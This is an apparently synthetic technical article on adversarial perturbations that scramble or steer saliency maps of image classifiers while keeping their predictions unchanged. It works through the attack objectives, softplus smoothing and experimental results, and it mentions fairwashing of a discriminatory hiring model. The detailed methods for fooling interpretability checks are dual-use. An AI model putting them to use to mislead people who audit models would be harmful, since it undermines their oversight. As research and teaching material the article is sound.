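# Adversarial input perturbations that change saliency maps but not predictions

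## Saliency maps and what it means for one to be fragile

A saliency map is a picture that shows how important each part of an image is to one of a machine-learning model's predictions. If a network labels a photograph "fire engine", the map might be bright along the ladder and dark over the sky. Engineers use these maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, and a doctor might use one to decide which part of a scan deserves a second look. A procedure that produces the importance scores is called an attribution method. When the input is a sentence or a row of a table, the scores are just called "attribution".

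*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) shows that changing a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice can move its saliency map to a different part of the image, even though the network still gives the photograph the same label. In the paper's example, a network classifies a pathology slide as malignant and the map highlights one region of tissue. The network also classifies an almost identical slide as malignant, but the map highlights another region. A doctor who used the second map to choose a biopsy site would choose the wrong place.

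A prediction-preserving perturbation is a small change to the input that does not change the predicted class. Attribution fragility means that such a perturbation can greatly change the attribution. A precise definition requires some background on how a classifier works and how attribution methods produce a saliency map from it.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs one number, the class score, for each class it can recognise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, is 150,528 values between 0 and 255, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Most classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually work on the score before softmax, because the probability of "fire engine" can rise merely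 because the score for "ambulance" has fallen.

The network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and adds a constant, the bias. In many image networks, the unit then applies the function relu(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of such units, called a ReLU network, is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between off (outputting zero) and on, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. When a unit switches, the weights in that sum change abruptly.

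The gradient of the score S at a given input consists of one slope, ∂S/∂xᵢ, for each input feature xᵢ. Each slope is the rate at which S changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In a ReLU network, the slopes are the weights of the linear piece that contains the input. Backpropagation computes all 150,528 of them in one backward pass.

### From gradients to importance scores

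Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the gradient map to deep image classifiers. Their reasoning starts from the easy case. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels over the whole input space, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is nothing so simple, but close to one particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. So the score for feature i is

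Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

and for a colour image the map takes the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A bright pixel is one where the smallest change moves the class score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tried this out in a 2013 competition on locating objects in photographs. Boxes drawn from the maps gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from image labels and had never had the position of an object as a training signal. The maps carry real information about where things are.

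But a slope describes the function only near the input, which can mislead where the function has flattened out. This is called the saturation problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient map assigns x no importance, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

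Multiplying each slope by the value of its feature gives gradient times input:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. The estimate is exact for a purely linear model. In a ReLU network it still fails under saturation, because a zero gradient makes the product zero whatever the input. It can also jump when the input barely changes, which bears directly on fragility. For a single unit that computes relu(x − 10), raising x from 9.9 to 10.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.1, but it raises gradient times input from 0 to 10.1, about a hundred times the output.

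Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the single slope with an average of slopes. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as an all-black image. The method then takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages, and multiplies by the distance that each feature travelled:

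IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the line approximates the integral. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In the saturating example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by 2 gives x a score of 1, the full change in output.

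The attributions that integrated gradients produces depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, works through the function x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½ of the credit. With baseline (1, 0), all the credit goes to x₂, since only x₂ differs between baseline and input. Neither answer is an error, so two maps can disagree without any attack. A fair test of fragility therefore has to hold the baseline fixed while the input changes.

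DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it does so unit by unit inside the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, set it out as follows. Run the network once on the reference and once on the input, and note for each unit the difference Δ between its two activations. Contributions must satisfy a rule called summation-to-delta, under which the contributions of a unit's inputs add up to that unit's own Δ. To pass importance backwards, each connection gets a multiplier. For a weighted sum the multiplier is just the weight. For a ReLU with input x and output y, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to

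m = Δy / Δx

which is the slope over the whole step from reference to input instead of the slope at the end of it. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule like the one for derivatives, and a feature's final score is its multiplier times its difference from the reference. For relu(x − 10) with reference 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.9 and 0.1 at x = 10.1, with no leap.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for the finite steps DeepLIFT uses. Two networks that compute the same function but are implemented differently can therefore have different DeepLIFT scores. Integrated gradients avoids this because it uses only gradients of the overall function.

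Two other methods work by removing features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random sets of words or greys out random patches of an image and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which reveals the features to the model one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected prediction, and averages that shift over all possible orders. This average is the feature's Shapley value, which comes from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The scores add up to the difference between the model's average output and its output for this input.

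### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write I(x) for the map that some attribution method produces for the input x, and D for a measure of how far two maps differ. Ghorbani and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding the perturbation δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every feature i, and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x.

An attacker might choose D to be the number of the 1,000 most important pixels that drop out of the top 1,000. Before comparing maps, Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and divide each map by its total, so that the scores sum to one. Otherwise a perturbation that doubled every score could count as a large change, even though the map would look the same and the pixels would keep their ranking.

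The number ε limits how much any single value can change. A typical setting is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 150,528 values can change at once, each in whichever direction helps the attacker. The limit ε sets is called a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of δ. One could instead limit the number of altered pixels or the Euclidean length of δ, but either would let a few pixels change drastically. The bound only approximates invisibility, since a change of 8 is easier to notice in a clear sky than in grass.

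Requiring only that the predicted class stay the same is a fairly weak condition. The classifier's confidence could fall from 99% to 51% without changing the label, and if the saliency map also changed, one could argue that it had tracked a real change in the model's output. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires the whole output vector to stay approximately constant. Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, though they report that confidence did not change significantly either.

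Researchers have known since 2013 that an imperceptible change to an image can make a network mislabel it, producing what is known as an adversarial example. That kind of attack aims to change the prediction, while an attack on a saliency map must leave it unchanged. If the label flips from "fire engine" to "ambulance", the map explains a different class, so we would expect it to look different. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the restriction also makes the attack hard to notice, because anyone who checked the network's accuracy on the altered images would find nothing wrong.

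Attribution fragility in this sense concerns the worst perturbation within the limit, which an opponent would have to search for. Whether ordinary camera noise changes the attribution as much is a separate empirical question. Researchers can also measure how fast the attribution changes near an input, as the local Lipschitz estimate does, without searching for the worst perturbation.

### How far apart are two maps?

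Four measures recur in the experiments. One is the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of the two maps' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, −1 when it is a negative multiple plus a constant, and 0 when the maps have no linear relation. A few pixels with very high scores can dominate it.

Spearman's rank correlation between two saliency maps is the Pearson correlation of their feature ranks, with the most important feature ranked first. For n features without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two maps. Every feature counts equally, so in a photograph the order of thousands of nearly irrelevant background pixels strongly affects the result.

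Top-k intersection ignores all of those. It is the share of the k most important features that are still among the top k after the perturbation. Its value for unrelated maps depends on k. With 50,176 pixels and k = 1,000, two random maps would share about 2% of their top pixels.

A small example shows how much the choice of similarity measure matters. Suppose four features have saliency scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and a perturbation swaps the scores of the first two. The Pearson correlation between the original and perturbed maps is 0.96, the rank correlation is 0.8, and the top-2 intersection is 100%, but the top-1 intersection is zero. A user who looks only at the most important feature gets a different answer, while one who looks at the whole map would hardly see a change.

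None of these three measures makes any use of where the pixels are. Slide a speckled map one pixel to the left and top-k intersection can collapse, though a viewer would see the same picture. The structural similarity index, SSIM, is closer to what a person sees. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed it as a way to judge a distorted image by the loss of structural information. It compares small windows, commonly 11 by 11 pixels, at the same position in both images. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the average values in the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² for the variances, σ₁₂ for the covariance, and small constants c and k that keep the denominator away from zero, the index for one window is

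SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k))

The factors with μ compare brightness, and the factors with σ compare contrast and pattern. The average over all window positions is 1 for identical images. Dombrowski and colleagues use SSIM to compare both the photographs, where a high value means the perturbation is hard to see, and the maps.

Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far a map's centre of mass moved. Of their measures, this agreed best with how different the maps looked to a person. Random pixel changes lowered rank correlation and top-k intersection but mostly preserved the map's overall shape, so a low top-k intersection alone is weak evidence that an explanation's meaning has changed.

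### The smallest example

Fragility does not need a deep network. Imagine an alarm with two smoke sensors, x₁ and x₂, each reading between 0 and 1, that goes off when the larger reading passes 0.3. Its score is max(x₁, x₂), and one ReLU is enough to compute it:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂)

When x₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, and adding x₂ gives x₁. When x₂ is larger, the ReLU outputs zero, which leaves x₂.

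At the input (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51 and its gradient is (1, 0), so a small change in the first sensor's reading changes the score, while a small change in the second's has no effect. At (0.50, 0.51), the score is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1). Both gradients are correct. Each reading has moved by 0.01, which is 1% of its range and well inside the 3% that image attacks usually allow. The alarm sounds in both cases, but all the importance has shifted from the first sensor to the second. The top-1 intersection is zero, and the rank and Pearson correlations are both −1, the lowest possible value.

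The other attribution methods can be worked out by hand for the same two inputs, with (0, 0) as baseline or reference:

| Attribution method | Scores at (0.51, 0.50) | Scores at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) |

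Averaging along a path does not help integrated gradients here, because the same reading is larger all along the straight line from (0, 0). Completeness does not help either, because the scores add up to 0.51 in every row but the first, and completeness does not constrain how that total is divided between the two readings.

The last row uses RevealCancel, an alternative DeepLIFT rule that Shrikumar and colleagues designed for the mirror-image function min(x₁, x₂), where they had found the same all-or-nothing split. The rule separates the positive from the negative inputs to a ReLU and averages the effect of each with and without the other. For this function the result equals the Shapley value, and the perturbation shifts each score by only 0.01.

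The even split is not necessarily the right one. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, which sets the output, and the Shapley value gives half to each. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". In the alarm example, it is true both that the first sensor alone determines the score at (0.51, 0.50) and that either sensor would have set off the alarm.

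The swap also requires the two readings to be close. A change of at most ε per feature can shift the gap x₁ − x₂ by at most 2ε. At (0.90, 0.10) the gap is 0.80, so no perturbation below 0.40 per sensor can change the gradient. Only inputs near the line x₁ = x₂, where the ReLU switches, are fragile in this way.

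## Attacks that scramble a saliency map

The two-sensor alarm has a single ReLU, so anyone can find the swap by looking at the formula. An image classifier has about 150,000 input values and very many ReLUs. Nobody can tell from its weights which small change to a photograph will change the saliency map, so an attacker has to search for one. Ghorbani and colleagues published a search procedure in 2017, and researchers who test or defend attribution methods have reused it many times since.

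Chang and Lipson (2019), in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, describe the procedure as a modification of the fast gradient sign method, a 2014 attack on predictions. That method computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. Ghorbani and colleagues replace the error with a measure of how far the map has changed, and they take hundreds of small steps instead of one large one. Chang and Lipson picture the attack on predictions as pushing an image across a decision boundary, and the attack on maps as pushing it along the boundary, inside the region where the label stays the same.

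### The search

As before, D(x, x′) measures how much the saliency maps of the original photograph x and an altered copy x′ differ. The attacker chooses D, the limit ε, a step size α and a number of steps P, then searches as follows.

1. Start from the photograph itself, x⁰ = x.
2. At step p, compute the gradient of D with respect to every value of the current image, and move each value by α in the direction that increases D: xᵖ = xᵖ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇D(x, xᵖ⁻¹)).
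3. Clip the result, so that any value more than ε away from its original goes back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. After P steps, look through all the images x¹ to xᴾ, discard those whose label has changed, and keep the one with the largest D.

Taking only the sign of each gradient entry discards its size, but it gives the best small step when there is a limit on how far each input value can change. If g is the gradient of D, a small step s raises D by about Σgᵢsᵢ. If each sᵢ must lie between −α and α, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full α in the direction of its own gᵢ, and the sum is then α·Σ|gᵢ|. Because the sum has 150,000 terms, changes too small to see can add up to a large increase in D.

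Ghorbani and colleagues used α = 0.5 and P = 300. With ε = 8, a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after 16 steps. After that, the search can improve D mostly by reversing the direction of values, and a value needs 32 steps to move from +8 to −8.

The gradient of D carries no information about the label, which the attack uses only at step 4. If the image drifts into another class at iteration 40 and never comes back, the remaining iterations are useless, and the attacker must use the best image from the first 39. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this by adding a term to the objective that penalises changes in the network's output during the attack.

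### The top-k and mass-centre objectives

The number of pixels that drop out of the top k only changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore use the total importance of the original top k pixels:

D(x, x′) = − Σ_{i∈B} I(x′)ᵢ

Here B is the set of the k most important pixels in the original photograph, and it stays fixed throughout the search. Each map is scaled to sum to one, so any importance that leaves B must move to other pixels. The top-k objective does not depend on which pixels gain it, so the importance may move across the picture or only to a neighboring pixel.

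The mass-centre objective does depend on position. The centre of mass of a map with W columns and H rows is the average pixel position, weighted by importance:

C(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ I(x)ᵢⱼ · (i, j)

and the attacker maximises the distance that it travels:

D(x, x′) = ‖C(x′) − C(x)‖₂

Suppose a map has 60% of its importance on an animal's head at column 50 and 40% on a fence at column 150. Its centre lies at column 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 150 = 90. If a perturbation reverses the two shares, the centre moves to column 110, and D is 20 pixels. The top k pixels may all still be in the top k, but a viewer would now think that the network relied mostly on the fence. The objective misses some large changes, because the centre does not move if a single bright patch in the middle splits into two equal patches at the left and right edges.

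The attacker has to change the image slightly at random before starting gradient ascent. At first, the distance between the original and perturbed saliency maps is zero, and the distance function has a kink there, so it has no gradient.

The paper's third objective pulls importance into a region that the attacker picks.

### Why the attacker needs softplus

Step 2 of the search requires the gradient of D, and D depends on the map. A gradient map consists of first derivatives of the class score, so the attacker needs second derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, because the map is constant within each linear piece of the network. The sign of D's gradient is then zero, and step 2 leaves the image unchanged in all 300 iterations.

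The alarm is a small example of the problem. At readings of (0.54, 0.50) its gradient is (1, 0), and it stays (1, 0) until the two readings are equal. The derivatives at that point therefore don't indicate that the border lies towards a lower first reading and a higher second one.

Ghorbani and colleagues get round this by replacing each ReLU with softplus while they compute the gradient of D. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, describe the substitution as a common technique for attacks on ReLU networks. Softplus is the function

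s(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

which follows ReLU closely when z is far from zero and rounds off the corner in between. Its slope is 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 where the slope of ReLU jumps. The slope of that slope is positive everywhere and peaks at z = 0 with the value β/4.

Replacing the alarm's ReLU with softplus at β = 10 changes its gradient at (0.54, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.40). The first sensor's share now falls at a rate of 2.4 if its own reading falls or the other reading rises. An attacker who uses the top-k objective with k = 1, a limit of 0.03 and steps of 0.01 lowers the first reading and raises the second three times, reaching (0.51, 0.53). The attacker then puts the ReLU back. The real alarm's gradient has changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while its score has fallen from 0.54 to 0.53 and the alarm still sounds.

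The choice of β involves a compromise, which the same input makes visible:

| β | Gradient of the smoothed alarm | Rate at which the first sensor's importance changes with its reading | Largest gap between softplus and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.40) | 2.4 | 0.069 |
| 100 | (0.98, 0.02) | 1.8 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0007 |

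At β = 1,000 the smoothed alarm is almost identical to the real one, so the attacker has almost as little slope to follow as before. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, the rate would round to exactly zero. At β = 1 the attacker has plenty of slope to follow, but it is the slope of a different function, which splits the importance almost evenly where the real alarm gives all of it to one sensor. In a network with many ReLUs, a small β also means that the direction of each step depends partly on units that no allowed perturbation could switch on or off.

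A perturbation that scrambles the smoothed network's saliency map might not scramble the original network's map. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the images they found using the smoothed softplus network are effective attacks on the original ReLU network. They use the softplus network only to search for perturbations, and the scrambled maps come from the ReLU network that the user runs.

The zero derivative applies strictly to gradient maps. Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by the distance from the baseline, and that distance varies smoothly with the input even in a ReLU network. Without softplus, an attacker's derivative would include the change in the map due to the distance but miss the change due to the slopes. DeepLIFT's multipliers are ratios of finite differences, so they also vary smoothly with the input for a ReLU that is on.

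Second derivatives take a lot of computation. Each step of the search needs one backward pass through the network to get the map and another to differentiate it. For integrated gradients with 100 points along the path, 300 steps require 30,000 gradients per photograph, and the attacker must differentiate each one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) still gives this as the reason testing attributions against an adversary takes so much computation.

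A perturbation made to change one method's saliency map often changes another's too. Wang and colleagues perturbed 200 ImageNet photographs, targeting only the gradient map of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and then recomputed the other attributions. The integrated gradients maps also changed, and by more than those from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. An attacker with only enough compute to target the gradient map can therefore still damage an explanation that a user computes with integrated gradients.

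### What happened to 512 photographs

For their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and SqueezeNet, a compact classifier from 2016. They randomly sampled 512 test photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly and attacked three kinds of saliency map for each: gradient maps, integrated gradients with 100 points, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used the dataset's average colour as the baseline.

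The control added +ε or −ε to each pixel at random. This is a demanding control because every value moves by the full amount, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −8 and +8 would have a root-mean-square size of only 4.6. It also matches the attack well in size, because the attack moves in signed steps and so pushes many values to the limit too.

Random noise of size 8 left, on average, less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after it was added, for all three methods. An attack's top-1000 intersection should therefore be compared with about 30% rather than 100%. If an attack of the same size left a 10% overlap, for example, random noise would account for at least 70 of the 90 points lost, and the search for at most 20.

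In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues repeated the experiment on SqueezeNet and found the same thing. They argue that top-k intersection exaggerates the change. They also tried random noise on ResNet-50, where the average overlap was 38% for gradient maps, 29% for DeepLIFT and 26% for integrated gradients, so the high baseline is not limited to one small network.

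The top-k and mass-centre attacks both lowered rank correlation and top-1000 intersection more than this baseline did. Their effects on these two measures were similar, although only the top-k attack targets the top pixels. The mass-centre attack moved the map's centre of mass by far the furthest, and its changes were the most obvious to a viewer.

The mass-centre attack is designed to maximise centre shift, which partly explains its lead on that measure. The comparison is still informative because random noise of the same size mostly preserves a map's overall shape. The centre shift and the printed maps are evidence that an attacker can redirect a viewer's attention.

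The paper shows these comparisons only as curves, so the ranking of the attacks is better supported than the exact differences between them.

The printed examples are less consistent with the finding that confidence hardly changed. For one photograph of a llama, Ghorbani and colleagues report confidences that differ by more than 15 percentage points between the original and the perturbed copy, so part of the change in that saliency map may reflect a real change in the model's output.

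#### Integrated gradients held up best

Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, whether measured by rank correlation, top-1000 intersection or centre shift. This is plausible because the method averages slopes along a path from the baseline to the photograph. To change that average, an attacker has to change the slopes over a good part of the path, most of which is far from the photograph.

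However, an attack can show only that a method is fragile, not that it is robust. If the search finds no bad perturbation, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Attacks on integrated gradients are harder to optimise because every step requires differentiating 100 gradients, so some of the method's advantage could come from the difficulty of the search. The transfer result of Wang and colleagues is a reason for caution, as is the ResNet-50 noise test, in which integrated gradients kept fewer of its top pixels than the other two methods.

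In a smaller test on 100 ImageNet photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes importance backwards layer by layer and is not directly based on the gradient. They report that this attack succeeded too.

#### Smaller images were less fragile

The same attacks changed saliency maps less on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Ghorbani and colleagues trained their own network for it, with six convolutional layers and an accuracy of 73%. Both attacks were stronger than random noise and about equal to each other in rank correlation and top-100 intersection. Integrated gradients was again the most robust method.

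They take the difference between the datasets as support for their view that inputs with more dimensions are more fragile. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, about a fiftieth as many as an ImageNet photograph. Their reading is reasonable, but the networks and the number of classes also differed.

The overlap measure also differed between the datasets. Two unrelated maps share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels on ImageNet but about 10% of their top 100 on CIFAR-10, which makes maps of the smaller images look more stable than they are. Wang and colleagues removed this difference in their own tests by comparing the top 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and the top 1,000 on ImageNet, about 2% of the pixels in both cases.

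Later users have also changed other settings. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) tests its defence with the top-k attack at the usual size of 8, but with 50 steps of size 1 and k = 100 on small images. Wang and colleagues run the attack at sizes 2, 4, 8 and 16 and combine the results into one score. A shorter search may miss perturbations that a longer one would find, so surviving 50 steps is an easier test than surviving 300. A robustness figure for "the top-k attack" means little without the number of steps, the step size, k and the score for random noise.

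### The same attack on training examples

Some explanations rank training examples instead of pixels. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate how much the network's error on a test image would change if a given training image had counted for more during training. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked this method with a single signed step, chosen to lower the influence of the three most influential training images. They used Inception v3, with only its last layer retrained, on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers. Over 200 test images, a perturbation of size 8 left on average only two of the five most influential training images in the top five, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while the training images offered as the explanation changed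 from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random noise did much less harm here than it did to saliency maps. Even at a size of about 10, the rank correlation between the influences before and after stayed at 0.8 on average, so the attack itself caused nearly all of the damage.

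## Attacks that steer a saliency map to a chosen target

A scrambled saliency map is useless as an explanation, but it may also make the user suspicious. An attacker who wants the user to believe a particular false explanation needs a map that looks sensible but highlights the wrong part of the input. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, describe how a company whose hiring model discriminates could tamper with explanations so that they show harmless features, a practice called fairwashing.

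### Moving importance into a region

The simplest way to steer a map is to name a region. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with the third of their objectives:

D(x, x′) = Σ_{i∈A} I(x′)ᵢ

A is the set of pixels in the region. Each map sums to one, so D is the share of total importance inside A. The attacker maximises D with the same signed steps as in the top-k and mass-centre attacks.

Their example is a photograph of a trailer truck with a cloud above it. SLIC, an algorithm that divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, outlined the cloud, and the attacker used that patch as the target region A. With ε = 8 the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps all shifted to the cloud.

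The paper contains a few more examples but no averages, because the attack needs a target region in each image. SLIC could have supplied a random region for each of the 512 photographs in the main experiment, which would have made it possible to measure a success rate. Without one, the truck example shows that such perturbations exist but not how common they are. The objective also ignores the shape of the map, so importance concentrated on one pixel of the cloud scores the same as importance spread evenly over it.

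### Copying a complete map

Dombrowski and colleagues set a stricter goal. Their attacker picks a complete target map hᵗ, with a score for every pixel, and looks for an altered photograph x′ whose own map matches it. With h for the attribution method and g for the network's output vector, the attacker minimises

L = ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The map term, ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖², is the squared distance between the current map and the target. The output term, ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖², grows when any class score changes from its original value, even if the predicted label stays the same. The constant γ sets the weight of the output term relative to the map term.

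The attacker runs gradient descent on the pixel values, taking 500 steps for integrated gradients and 1,500 for the other methods, and clamps the pixels after each step so that x′ remains a valid image. Neither the clamping nor the loss keeps x′ close to the original photograph. The perturbation stays small only because the search starts at the original and takes small steps, so the attacker has to check the perturbation's size afterwards.

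In their experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the map error by 10¹¹ and the output error by 10⁶. The map error needs a large weight because it is tiny. A map of 224 by 224 pixels whose scores sum to one has an average score of about 0.00002. If every pixel were wrong by that much, the mean squared error would be only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the weight turns into 40.

As in the scrambling attacks, the search uses softplus in place of ReLU. To get round the compromise over β, the attacker starts with a small value and raises it. At step t of T,

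β(t) = 10 · 10^(t/T)

so β is 10 at the start, about 32 halfway through and 100 at the end. The gain over a fixed β was slight. On one network, DenseNet-121, the range had to be 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map.

After the search, the attacker puts the ReLUs back and recomputes the map to check that the attack works on the original network. In the two-sensor alarm, suppose the attacker starts from readings of (0.54, 0.50) and wants the gradient to be (0.5, 0.5). The search moves the readings to (0.52, 0.52), where the softplus alarm has exactly that gradient and the map term is zero. But the real alarm's gradient can only be (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the attack fails.

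### Six hundred runs

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, 100 times for each of six attribution methods. For each run, they picked two ImageNet test photographs at random, then perturbed one and used the other's saliency map as the target. In the paper's illustration, the perturbed photograph shows a dog and the target is the map of a cat.

Three of the six methods were the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The others also work backwards through the network but change the rules on the way:

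- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a relevance of 1 at the predicted class and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs. With the rule used here, an input's share is proportional to its activation times its weight, and negative weights count as zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit, they receive 75% and 25% of its relevance.
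- Pattern attribution multiplies each weight by a pattern learned from training data before passing importance back.

The relevance shares that LRP assigns depend on activations, which vary smoothly within each linear piece of the network. The attacker can therefore follow a gradient even with ReLU, and raising β during the search did not speed up the attack on LRP.

The model's predicted class stayed the same for all 600 altered photographs. For each method, the median length of the change in the output vector was about 0.001, so in a typical run no class probability changed by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The objection to the llama example therefore does not apply here, because the output barely changed while the map did.

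The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets on SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error, which the paper presents as box plots. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), an earlier paper on the defence that Rieger and Hansen tested in 2020, gives Pearson scores of 0.74 for gradient maps and 0.81 for LRP after similar attacks on 100 photographs.

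Two unrelated saliency maps already resemble each other to some degree, which depends on the attribution method. Any score based on similarity to the target map therefore needs a correction, so Rieger and Hansen subtract the similarity that the original map had to the target. If a dog image's map has a correlation of 0.2 with the target cat map before the attack and 0.9 after it, the attack's score is 0.7.

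In the 2019 paper, the mean squared change to the photographs was 0.0027 for attacks on gradient maps and 0.0047 for attacks on LRP. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are typical changes of about 13 and 17 on the 0 to 255 scale, well above the limit of 8 in the truck example. The paper reports no visible difference, but copying a whole map seems to take a larger perturbation than is usually allowed for scrambling one.

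The attack also worked on other networks, though Dombrowski and colleagues did not test every combination. They got similar scores when they attacked the gradient map on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-10 they attacked only LRP, on a VGG-16 with about 92% accuracy, and showed two example images.

### How arbitrary the target can be

The paper's abstract states that explanations "can be manipulated arbitrarily". The 600 runs support a narrower claim, because every target was the map of another photograph, made with the same method and network. Such a target has the texture that the method normally produces, and for a gradient map, at least one input is certain to yield it, namely the other photograph. In one example that goes further, the target was a picture of a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated, and the resulting map displayed the sentence.

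Later work using the attack has mostly chosen maps of natural images as targets. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) uses the map of a random input from a different class, rescaled to have the same total as the original map. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation can be made to look like a wrong one, but it does not cover targets that no natural image would produce.

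There is no proof that an attacker can reach every target. The paper's theorem relates the change in a gradient map to the curvature of the network's level sets, but it puts only an upper limit on manipulation. The alarm is a counterexample to the claim that every target is reachable, because no input gives it an even split. An image network has far more linear pieces, and so far more gradient maps, but the attacker still has to find a suitable piece close to the photograph.

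Summaries of this work tend to omit these limits. Sarpong and Commey write that the attribution can change by an amount C that "can be made arbitrarily large". This cannot be true of gradient maps for a fixed ReLU network, which has finitely many linear pieces and therefore a largest gradient. Two maps whose scores are positive and sum to one can differ by at most 2, summed over all scores. Their survey also lists Grad-CAM, a method that highlights coarse regions using a late layer of the network, among the methods the two original papers attacked, but neither paper attacked it.

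### A re-run on VGG-16 in 2026

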